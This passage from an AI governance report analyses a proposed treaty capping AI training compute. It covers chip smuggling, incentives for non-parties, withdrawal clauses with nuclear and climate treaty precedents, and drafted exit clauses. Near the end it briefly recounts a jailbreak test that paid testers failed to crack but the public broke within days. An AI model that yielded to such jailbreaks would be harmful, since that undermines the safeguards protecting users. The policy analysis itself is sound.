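The team concedes that states outside the treaty could cause trouble in other ways. Researchers might move to these states, or a party might secretly run a project in one. Companies there that are free of safety rules could undercut companies in member states, so the team would ban imports of AI services from non-parties. The ban would be hard to enforce fully, because a party could block a foreign chatbot but couldn't tell whether a foreign company had used a forbidden model to design a drug or write a program.

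### Smuggling, Chinese chips and downloadable models

Smugglers get around chip controls. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If those 140,000 chips were all H100s running in one cluster at 50 per cent efficiency, they could pass the training cap in four hours and reach 10^26 FLOP in 17 days.

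China also makes its own AI chips. An American official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could produce no more than 200,000 that year. In December, Reuters reported that Chinese engineers had built a prototype of the kind of machine only ASML sells, though it had not yet produced working chips. This supports the MIRI Technical Governance Team's view that Chinese progress has been slow. Even so, that progress is enough to exceed a cap of 10^24, so a coalition without China could not rely on denying it chips.

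If China joined the treaty, the states that stay out would be a much smaller problem. Inspectors would count the chips in China, the main destination for smuggled chips, and monitor its factories. The remaining outsiders would have less money and no complete supply chain. But they wouldn't need many chips to exceed the cap. A smuggling operation one hundredth the size of the 2024 estimate would deliver 1,400, enough to do so in 17 days.

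Waiting for old chips to fail would not help much either, unless the treaty also slowed research. Suppose a non-party has 100,000 H100s, and a fifth of those still working fail each year. After five years it has about 33,000. If algorithms still become three times as efficient every year, those 33,000 chips can do work that would take about 8 million H100s today.

Models that anyone can download weaken chip denial further. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, according to Scher and colleagues, so every non-party already has access to models trained with more compute than the cap allows. A non-party would need far fewer chips to improve one of these models than to train a new one. With 1,000 H100s, it could reach the MIRI draft's limit for further training of old models, 10^23 FLOP, in 2.3 days. Parties can stop their own companies from publishing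 stronger models, but they can't recall copies that have already been downloaded.

Denying chips would probably slow AI development in a poor or isolated country by years and make a large project easier to spot. It would give much less protection against a country that already has tens of thousands of chips, such as a Gulf state that has invested heavily in data centres. The coalition would need to persuade those countries to join.

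### What joiners could be offered

The most natural thing to offer states outside the treaty is computing power. Under the MIRI draft, parties can buy AI chips with a presumption of approval, and the MIRI Technical Governance Team would add access to the coalition's own clusters, technical help and cost-sharing. Forethought's plan reserves equity for countries that stop training frontier models. Like the ozone treaty's exemption, this rewards restraint rather than signing. A coalition could also promise to defend a country that gave up its own AI programme.

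Governments have reason to distrust such promises. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet warheads on its territory and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders, but Russia seized Crimea twenty years later. Also in 1994, the United States promised North Korea two power reactors in return for freezing its plutonium programme. Construction fell years behind, the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, and nobody finished the reactors. In 2009 rich countries promised poorer ones $100 billion a year for climate measures by 2020, but reached that sum two years late.

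A country that joins takes a risk, because it gives something up before it is paid. Suppose it gives up 100 today for a promised 150 in ten years. Ignoring interest, the deal is worth taking only if the country thinks the chance of payment is above two thirds. Once it has handed over its chips, it has little left to bargain with, and if the leading states later built superintelligence, they might need nothing from anyone else. The promise is much safer if the country gives up 10 and receives 15 each year, because it would lose only 10 before noticing that the payments had stopped.

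Barrett concluded that the hardest part of the ozone treaty was getting rich countries to pay poor ones, rather than getting them to cut their own emissions. An AI treaty that paid states to join early would need money from the start, and the sums could be far larger. The MIRI draft's preamble mentions preserving access to the benefits of AI, but the draft doesn't fix how much computing a state would receive for joining. It also repeats a weakness of the nuclear bargain, because a state that joins can still be denied technology. Buying chip-making equipment would require the consent of every member of the Executive Council, so India could accept inspections and the United States or China could still veto its chip factory.

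### Whether the regime would entrench the leaders

A treaty like this could preserve the lead of the countries now ahead in AI. Its rules on training and inspection are unequal, and the American and Chinese governments would decide who may buy chips. Writing about climate treaties, Barrett warns that blunt trade restrictions lack legitimacy if they enforce an unfair agreement, and that they may provoke retaliation or a trade war.

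Supporters of a halt reply that the cap restricts the leaders most, since only they are training models above it. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among their plan's disadvantages. Supporters also argue that most countries have no company that could train a frontier model soon, and that the gap might widen without a treaty. Scher and colleagues expect that control of an aligned superintelligence could rest with as few as one to ten people. A country outside the race would have no say in that outcome, and would share the risk if the system escaped control.

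These answers make a reasonable case for the cap, but not for the privileges the MIRI draft attaches to it. Preventing superintelligence doesn't require giving the United States and China a veto over another party's purchases, or letting them keep the benefits of existing models for themselves. The ozone treaty required rich countries to cut first and pay for the others. An AI treaty can't let latecomers catch up by training dangerous models, but it could give them access to the leading countries' existing models at cost.

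### A non-party clause for the example treaty

The example treaty could deal with outsiders like this:

1. From six months after the training cap starts, no party may export AI chips, or equipment for making them, to a non-party.
2. Paragraph 1 does not apply to a non-party that keeps the cap and lets the treaty's inspectors confirm this.
3. A party that passes its inspections may buy chips and equipment. Only the inspectors may block a sale, with appeal to the panel that rules on breaches.
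4. The United States and China each set aside 2 per cent of their AI computing for other parties, in monitored data centres, and pay the running costs a year in advance.
5. If either is more than 90 days late, inspectors approve no new training runs above 10^22 FLOP in that country until it pays.

The world has about 15 million H100-equivalents, 90 per cent of them in the two countries, so paragraph 4 would provide 270,000, or 2,700 for each of a hundred countries. With 2,700, a country could run existing models for its hospitals, schools and ministries, but it could also exceed the cap in nine days, so the chips have to stay under monitoring.

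Paragraph 3 is risky because a party could build a chip industry and then leave the treaty. Inspectors could limit how much equipment each country buys in a year, but too strict a limit would revive the nuclear complaint. Paragraph 5 gives joiners a remedy without loosening the cap. However, this remedy would require inspectors to refuse approvals to the two most powerful members, and either government might decide that ignoring the inspectors was cheaper than paying.

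## Setting the terms on which a state may leave

A party that leaves the example treaty becomes a non-party, so the export ban in the last clause starts to apply to it. But it keeps its chips, its engineers and whatever its inspectors learned in other countries' data centres. A drafter has to decide how easily a state may leave, how much warning it must give and what it must do before leaving.

A treaty's limits can stop binding a state in four ways. A party can withdraw, which ends its own duties. The treaty can expire on a date fixed in the text. The parties can relax the limits by an agreed procedure, for instance by raising the training cap from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP. Or a party can suspend its duties, which pauses them without ending its membership. The other parties will care which of these happens because it affects whether the limits still bind them. If an American company lawfully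 trains a model with 10^25 FLOP because the United States has withdrawn, the cap may still bind Chinese companies, but if the cap has expired or the parties have raised it, Chinese companies can do the same.

### If the text has no exit clause

Under Article 54 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a party may leave in the way the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties consent. If the treaty has no exit clause, no party may leave under Article 56 unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. A state that relies on either exception must give at least 12 months' notice.

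The reference to a treaty's "nature" is vague because the lawyers who prepared the Convention disagreed. *Terminating Treaties* (Helfer, 2012) describes how one of them, Humphrey Waldock, proposed a list under which states could leave trade treaties and military alliances, for example, but disarmament treaties would continue indefinitely. The Convention left out the list, but a government trying to leave an AI treaty that has no exit clause would still have to explain why a training cap is more like a trade deal than like disarmament.

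North Korea tried something similar in 1997, when it announced that it was leaving the main UN treaty on civil and political rights, which has no exit clause. The UN Secretary-General replied that withdrawal required the consent of every other party, and Denmark refused. In 2000 North Korea submitted an overdue report under the treaty, apparently accepting that it was still bound. But staying in that treaty was only a small burden for North Korea, and staying under a cap on AI training would be a larger one for a state that wanted to leave.

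Article 62 allows withdrawal on a narrower ground, a fundamental change of circumstances. The original circumstances must have been an essential basis of the parties' consent, and the change must radically transform what they still have to do. Finke thinks this could apply if a state outside the treaty gained a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the parties. But the change must also be one the parties did not foresee, and being overtaken by an outsider is one of the first things AI negotiators would discuss. A government that wants to be able to leave for that reason therefore needs a treaty clause that allows it.

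By default, a state that leaves remains responsible for breaches it committed while it was a party, including during the notice period. It must normally leave the whole treaty, so a government that objected only to the training cap would have to drop the reporting duty too. The treaty normally stays in force for everyone else, but Helfer cites a legal commentary that assumes it ends if it could not have started without the state that left. The example treaty's cap cannot start without the United States and China, so the text should specify whether the cap ends for everyone if either leaves.

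### Why governments want a way out

An exit clause can bring in states that would otherwise refuse to join. Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, argues that it lets them leave an agreement that turns out badly without losing much. For example, a government that sees a 60 per cent chance of gaining 5 from a treaty and a 40 per cent chance of losing 10 has an expected result of −1, so it stays out. If it could leave after losing only 2, it would expect to gain 2.2 and would join.

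Governments may also promise more if they can leave. A president who would reject a permanent cap of 10^24 FLOP might accept one that the country could abandon if a rival pulled ahead. And a state that can leave lawfully has less reason to stay in and cheat.

Every other party has the same right to leave, which makes cooperation harder to sustain. In the repeated game from earlier in the report, the promise held if the other side noticed cheating within six periods. If there is also a 10 per cent chance in each period that the other side lawfully leaves and cooperation ends, a government gives the next period a weight of 0.81 instead of 0.9, and the promise holds only if the other side notices cheating within three periods. States will also put less into a treaty that their partners may quit, and few governments would dismantle a chip factory to meet a cap that could end within months.

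States sometimes leave, or threaten to leave, in order to get their way. The United States quit the International Labour Organization in the 1970s and UNESCO in the 1980s, withdrew its funding, and rejoined after they had changed their behaviour. In an AI treaty, the United States or China could threaten to leave every time the parties discussed the cap.

Long notice periods are the usual compromise. In theory, a right to leave insures a state against change, while a long notice period protects it from sudden opportunism by others. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) presents these as predictions from earlier research, so they give a drafter weaker support than measured effects on membership would.

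Most treaties let states leave. *Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010) found exit clauses in 60 per cent of 142 agreements, but in fewer than half of the security agreements. *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* (Koremenos, 2016) found them in 70 per cent of a later sample, where only 13 agreements had no exit clause, escape clause or time limit.

Withdrawals are uncommon but tend to come in groups. Helfer reports 1,546 withdrawals across 5,416 multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004. All of them were from just 191 treaties, which lost an average of about eight parties each. Some of these group withdrawals are harmless, because states often leave an old treaty together when they join its replacement.

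### How states have left

Arms control treaties usually let a party withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. The leaving state normally has to describe these events, but it alone judges whether they are serious enough.

| Treaty | State leaving | Notice required | Notice given | Took effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | North Korea | 3 months | March 1993, then January 2003 | Disputed |
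| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | United States | 6 months | December 2001 | June 2002 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | United States | 6 months | February 2019 | August 2019 |
| Paris Agreement | United States | 1 year, after a 3-year wait | November 2019 | November 2020 |
| Paris Agreement | United States again | 1 year | January 2025 | January 2026 |
| Landmine ban | Five European states | 6 months | June to August 2025 | December 2025 to February 2026 |

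North Korea gave notice that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993, after nuclear inspectors asked to see two suspected waste sites. It suspended the notice one day before it was due to take effect. In January 2003 it blamed hostile American policy and a resolution by the inspectors' agency, revived the old notice, and announced that its withdrawal would take effect the next day. The Vienna Convention allows a state to revoke a notice but has no rule for pausing one, and many parties, including the United States, do not recognise the withdrawal. The dispute made little practical difference, since North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006, long after a new three-month notice period would have ended. UN sanctions followed, but the weapons programme continued.

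The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the missile treaty of 1987 were both meant to last indefinitely, but the United States left both. President Bush said the first hindered defences against "future terrorist or rogue-state missile attacks", a threat from outside the treaty, whose other party was Russia. Russia called the decision a mistake, and the day after the withdrawal took effect it declared that it was no longer bound by START II, a treaty on nuclear warheads that had never entered into force. The United States left the 1987 treaty in 2019 because, it said, Russia had broken it. According to Scher and colleagues, Russia announced in 2025 that it would no longer abide by that treaty either.

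The waiting period in the Paris Agreement kept the United States in the agreement for most of President Trump's first term. Trump announced in June 2017 that the country would leave, but no party could give notice until November 2019. The exit took effect on 4 November 2020, the day after he lost the election, and his successor brought the country back after 107 days. By Trump's second term the waiting period was over, and leaving took a year.

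*Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit* (Helfer, 2019) points out that even in 2017 a state could leave the Paris Agreement more quickly by leaving the parent climate convention, whose own waiting period had ended long before. If drafters put the training cap in a protocol to a framework convention, both texts need the same exit rules.

Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have all left the landmine ban, Poland last on 20 February 2026, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). All five border Russia, which never joined. A state leaving the ban must explain its reasons in full and wait six months. If it is in an armed conflict when the six months end, it cannot leave until the conflict is over. The Geneva Conventions have a similar rule. The ban's wartime rule did not affect the five, which were at peace, but it does affect Ukraine, which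 says it has "suspended" the ban while it is at war with Russia. Legal experts reject this, as do Canada and the UN, because the ban does not let a party suspend it.

A rule against leaving an AI treaty during armed conflict would hold states to the cap when they most wanted to break it. But the United States uses force abroad so often that its government might fear it could never leave. Lawyers would also argue about which strikes amounted to an armed conflict.

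Russia also chose suspension in February 2023, when it stopped carrying out New START. It could have withdrawn on three months' notice, but suspension let it drop inspections and data exchanges and still return without ratifying the treaty again. New START was due to last ten years from February 2011 and allowed only one extension, of up to five years. Russia and the United States agreed to extend it in 2021, two days before it was due to expire. It expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor in place.

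### Two designs for an AI treaty

Article XV of the MIRI draft gives the treaty unlimited duration. A party may leave under an extraordinary-events clause with 12 months' notice. During that year it must help inspectors certify that it will be unable to develop or deploy dangerous AI after it leaves. It must either transfer all its covered chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment to control approved by the Executive Council or make them permanently unusable. After leaving, it can still become a target of protective actions. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions go beyond any they could find in past treaties. In *Article XV*, the version published with the book, the treaty's own agency supervises the removal without the council members.

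Finke proposes a much shorter term, five years, for a treaty between the NATO states and China. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for loosening the treaty's limits. If the parties couldn't agree on conditions by the end of the term, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it. Any party could leave on four months' notice because of extraordinary events. Four months is at the 28th percentile of the 86 notice periods in Koremenos and Nau's data, so it is short but not unusual.

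The two designs respond to different dangers. Scher and colleagues fear that one party will leave to race towards superintelligence and that others will follow. In their design, the notice period protects the states that stay, so it should be long. Finke imagines that a country outside the treaty has acquired enough chips to match the leaders and is starting to build a data centre to house the chips. The parties then need to be free of the treaty's limits before the outsider finishes building, so the notice period should be no longer than the fastest construction time, about four months. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider could catch up.

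### Notice and breakout time

Breakout time is how long a state needs, after it breaks or leaves a treaty, to reach the result the treaty was meant to prevent. For illustration, that result here is a training run of 10^27 FLOP. A million H100s at 50 per cent efficiency would need 23 days, and the United States and China each have more than a million H100-equivalents. In the table, month 0 is the day the party gives notice and the day the outsider starts building.

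| Situation | Four months' notice | Twelve months' notice, if the party keeps its chips |
|---|---|---|
| A party leaves to race | It finishes in month 4.8 | It finishes in month 12.8 |
| An outsider builds in 4 months and finishes its run in month 4.8 | The party finishes at the same time | The party finishes 8 months later |
| An outsider builds in 12 months and finishes its run in month 12.8 | The party finishes 8 months earlier | The party finishes at the same time |

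If the leaver had really given up its chips, as the MIRI draft requires, it could not do the run in month 12 or catch up with an outsider. Scher and colleagues accept this because they think a race would be disastrous whoever won it. They would stop the outsider by denying it chips and, as a last resort, by force.

Finke's four-month notice period is only just long enough on Finke's own assumptions. If the party discovers the construction two months late, it finishes two months after the outsider. Finke also assumes a cap close to what the largest current data centres can do. With a cap of 10^24 FLOP, an outsider could exceed the cap with a small smuggled cluster, without building anything. This would not put the outsider ahead of the leading countries, whose existing models took far more computation, but a sensible notice period still depends on where the cap is.

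Short notice also leaves little time for anyone at home to object. In October 2016, South Africa gave notice that it was leaving the International Criminal Court (ICC). On 22 February 2017, a South African court ruled that the government should have asked parliament first, and the government revoked the notice in March. The ICC's treaty requires a year's notice. If it had required only four months, the withdrawal would have taken effect three days before the ruling.

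However, a year of warning helps only if the other parties use it. The departing state can spend that year hiring engineers and designing its first large run. Its rivals may also prepare to race, and if they do, nobody will have much reason to keep to the cap after the year ends.

A drafter can deal with the two dangers separately. The treaty can make withdrawal take twelve months but include a separate procedure that lets the parties raise the cap together within days if an outsider threatens to overtake them. The parties would then stay in the treaty and keep their inspectors, and they could lower the cap again once the outsider had joined or given up.

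### Whether a leaver would give up its chips

America's roughly 11 million H100-equivalents would be worth about $350 billion at 2025 prices. To remove them within a year, the government would have to ship out or destroy about 31,000 a day, and it would also lose the computers that run its existing AI services. A government leaving in order to race would not do this, and one leaving over an unrelated quarrel would find the requirement far out of proportion.

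The rule could still give early warning. If the departing state has to remove a quarter of its chips every three months and misses the first deadline, it is in breach while it is still a party. The other parties then have nine months to respond, and the missed deadline still counts as a breach after the state has left.

Some treaties still partly bind a state after it leaves. Investment treaties often protect existing investments for another ten to twenty years. An AI treaty could require a former party to admit chip inspectors for ten years. This would be harder to enforce, because investors can take a government to arbitration and try to collect damages, but no tribunal could make the United States or China open a data centre to inspectors.

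Scher and colleagues suggest stronger methods for parties that worry about withdrawals. Besides the shared chip licences described earlier, the United States and China could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's clusters, or put important data centres in third countries, which could seize them if the owner left the treaty. The host country would gain a great deal of influence over both powers, and neither seems likely to put its best computers where another government could take them.

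Countries that import their chips are easier to hold to a removal rule. American agreements on nuclear cooperation generally let the United States demand its materials and equipment back if the partner tests a nuclear device. Chip exporters could write the same right into their sales contracts. A country that rented chips abroad would lose access. The removal rule would therefore work best on the least important states, and applying it to everyone might deter the two most important ones from joining. Helfer warns that when exit is too hard, states may refuse to join, or stay in and break the rules.

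### When to loosen the limits

A fixed cap on training compute gets looser as algorithms improve. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as assumed earlier, then in five years a run of 10^24 FLOP will produce a model as capable as one that takes 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP today. Any increase in the cap that the parties agree on would loosen it further.

Finke uses the term "relaxation condition" for a stated condition for loosening the limits. Finke rates seven arrangements on four criteria. "Accuracy" means the limits loosen only when the parties have dealt with the risks. "Verifiability" means everybody can tell whether the condition has been met. The other two criteria are how much freedom a state keeps to change its mind and whether earlier treaties offer a successful precedent. Finke gives accuracy the most weight and precedent the least. The ratings are Finke's own judgements.

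| Arrangement | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal for extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Joint development project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
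| Conditions specified later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

A fixed date is easy to check, but it is unrelated to whether AI has become safer. Companies that expected the cap to end in 2032 could also use 2031 to prepare an enormous training run and start it the day the cap ended.

Progress in preparedness covers safety research and society's ability to cope with AI. The parties could ask a council of experts to judge this progress, but they would first have to agree on what question to ask. Finke's example is whether the risk of catastrophe over the next 25 years is substantially lower with the treaty than without it. Governments might reject the answer because they worry more about unemployment than about rogue AI, or because they are more or less cautious than the experts.

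A narrower technical test is easier to agree on but can mislead. Finke describes an AI system that paid testers attacked for about 3,000 hours without any of them getting harmful answers to all ten test questions. When its developers opened the test to the public, several people succeeded within five days. If the cap had depended on the first test, the parties would have raised it too soon.

Waiting for a period without AI incidents has a similar problem, because today's models may behave well while larger ones would not. Finke cites a database of 370 incidents in 2025, 211 of them attributed to malicious actors. Someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause incidents on purpose. Under the example treaty, a government that wanted the cap raised would also have a reason not to report its own accidents. Finke's "high" rating for verifiability therefore looks generous, especially as the United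 States and China have not yet published a shared definition of an incident.

The parties could also loosen the limits once they had set up a joint project to develop AI cautiously. Everyone would know whether the project existed. But if a particular country had to take part, it could keep the limits in place by refusing. The project could also become more powerful than any of its members.

Finke chooses to impose the limits now and specify the conditions later. The ozone treaties left the limits until later, but Finke thinks AI moves too fast for that.

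The weakness of Finke's plan is that a government that wants to end the cap can reject every proposal for five years and then refuse to extend the treaty. By contrast, under the MIRI draft, the Executive Council holds a review conference every three years, but the limits stay until both the United States and China agree to change them, so either country can keep them forever. A compromise would let the cap rise in steps after a deadline, so that neither government could end it overnight or freeze it permanently.

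### Whether human approval should last longer

There is a good case for keeping the approval duty after the cap ends. A higher cap allows larger runs, where a mistake could do more harm, and AI systems will probably be doing more of the research by then. The duty also burdens a country much less than the cap does, at least while reviews are quick compared with the work.

The duty depends on inspections continuing, though. If inspectors stop checking the approval log when the cap ends, a government could break the duty without anyone noticing. The reviewers' workload would also grow. With a million H100s instead of 100,000, a company could complete about 3,460 runs of 10^22 FLOP a day at the efficiency assumed for the earlier staffing figures, and would need 864 people to give each run two one-hour reviews. If the parties raised the approval threshold to 10^23 FLOP, it would need 87, the same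 number as with 100,000 H100s at the lower threshold.

The best argument against making the human approval duty permanent is that AI review may become safer than human review. The parties could test this by planting flawed requests, as described earlier, and comparing how many of them human and AI reviewers catch. If AI systems did much better, a rule that only humans may review would let through dangerous runs that AI reviewers would have caught. A human could still make the final decision using an AI system's analysis, though that decision might eventually become a formality. The parties should therefore be able to revise the approval duty, but separately from the cap, so that a government impatient to train larger models can't remove both in one step.

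### An exit clause for the example treaty

1. The reporting duty has no end date. A party may leave it on six months' notice.
2. The training cap stays at 10^24 FLOP for seven years unless the United States and China agree to change it. It then rises tenfold at the end of the seventh year and every year after that.
3. A party may leave the cap if it decides that extraordinary events related to AI have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give 12 months' notice and full reasons. Any other party may give notice within 30 days and leave on the same date.
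4. Inspections continue during the notice period. The leaver returns the chips and equipment it imported under the treaty, a quarter every three months, and a missed date counts as a breach.
5. If inspectors find that a non-party is preparing a run above the cap, the United States and China may jointly raise the cap at once, for six months at a time. No party may suspend the cap alone unless the panel has found that another party broke it.
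6. The approval duty, and the inspections it needs, continue after the cap ends or a party leaves it. A party may leave the approval duty only on 24 months' notice.

Under paragraph 2, the cap would reach 10^27 FLOP nine years after it started, even if the two governments had agreed on nothing. MIRI would object that the cap rises whether or not anyone has learned to control the systems it allows, and a government that expects to win the race would object to waiting so long. Paragraph 3 lets rivals leave at the same time, so that neither has to keep the cap for a month while the other trains without one.

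Paragraph 5 is the most fragile because it depends on Washington and Beijing believing the same evidence about a third country, which might be an ally of one of them. If only one government is convinced that the third country is about to overtake it, that government must either give a year's notice or break the treaty.
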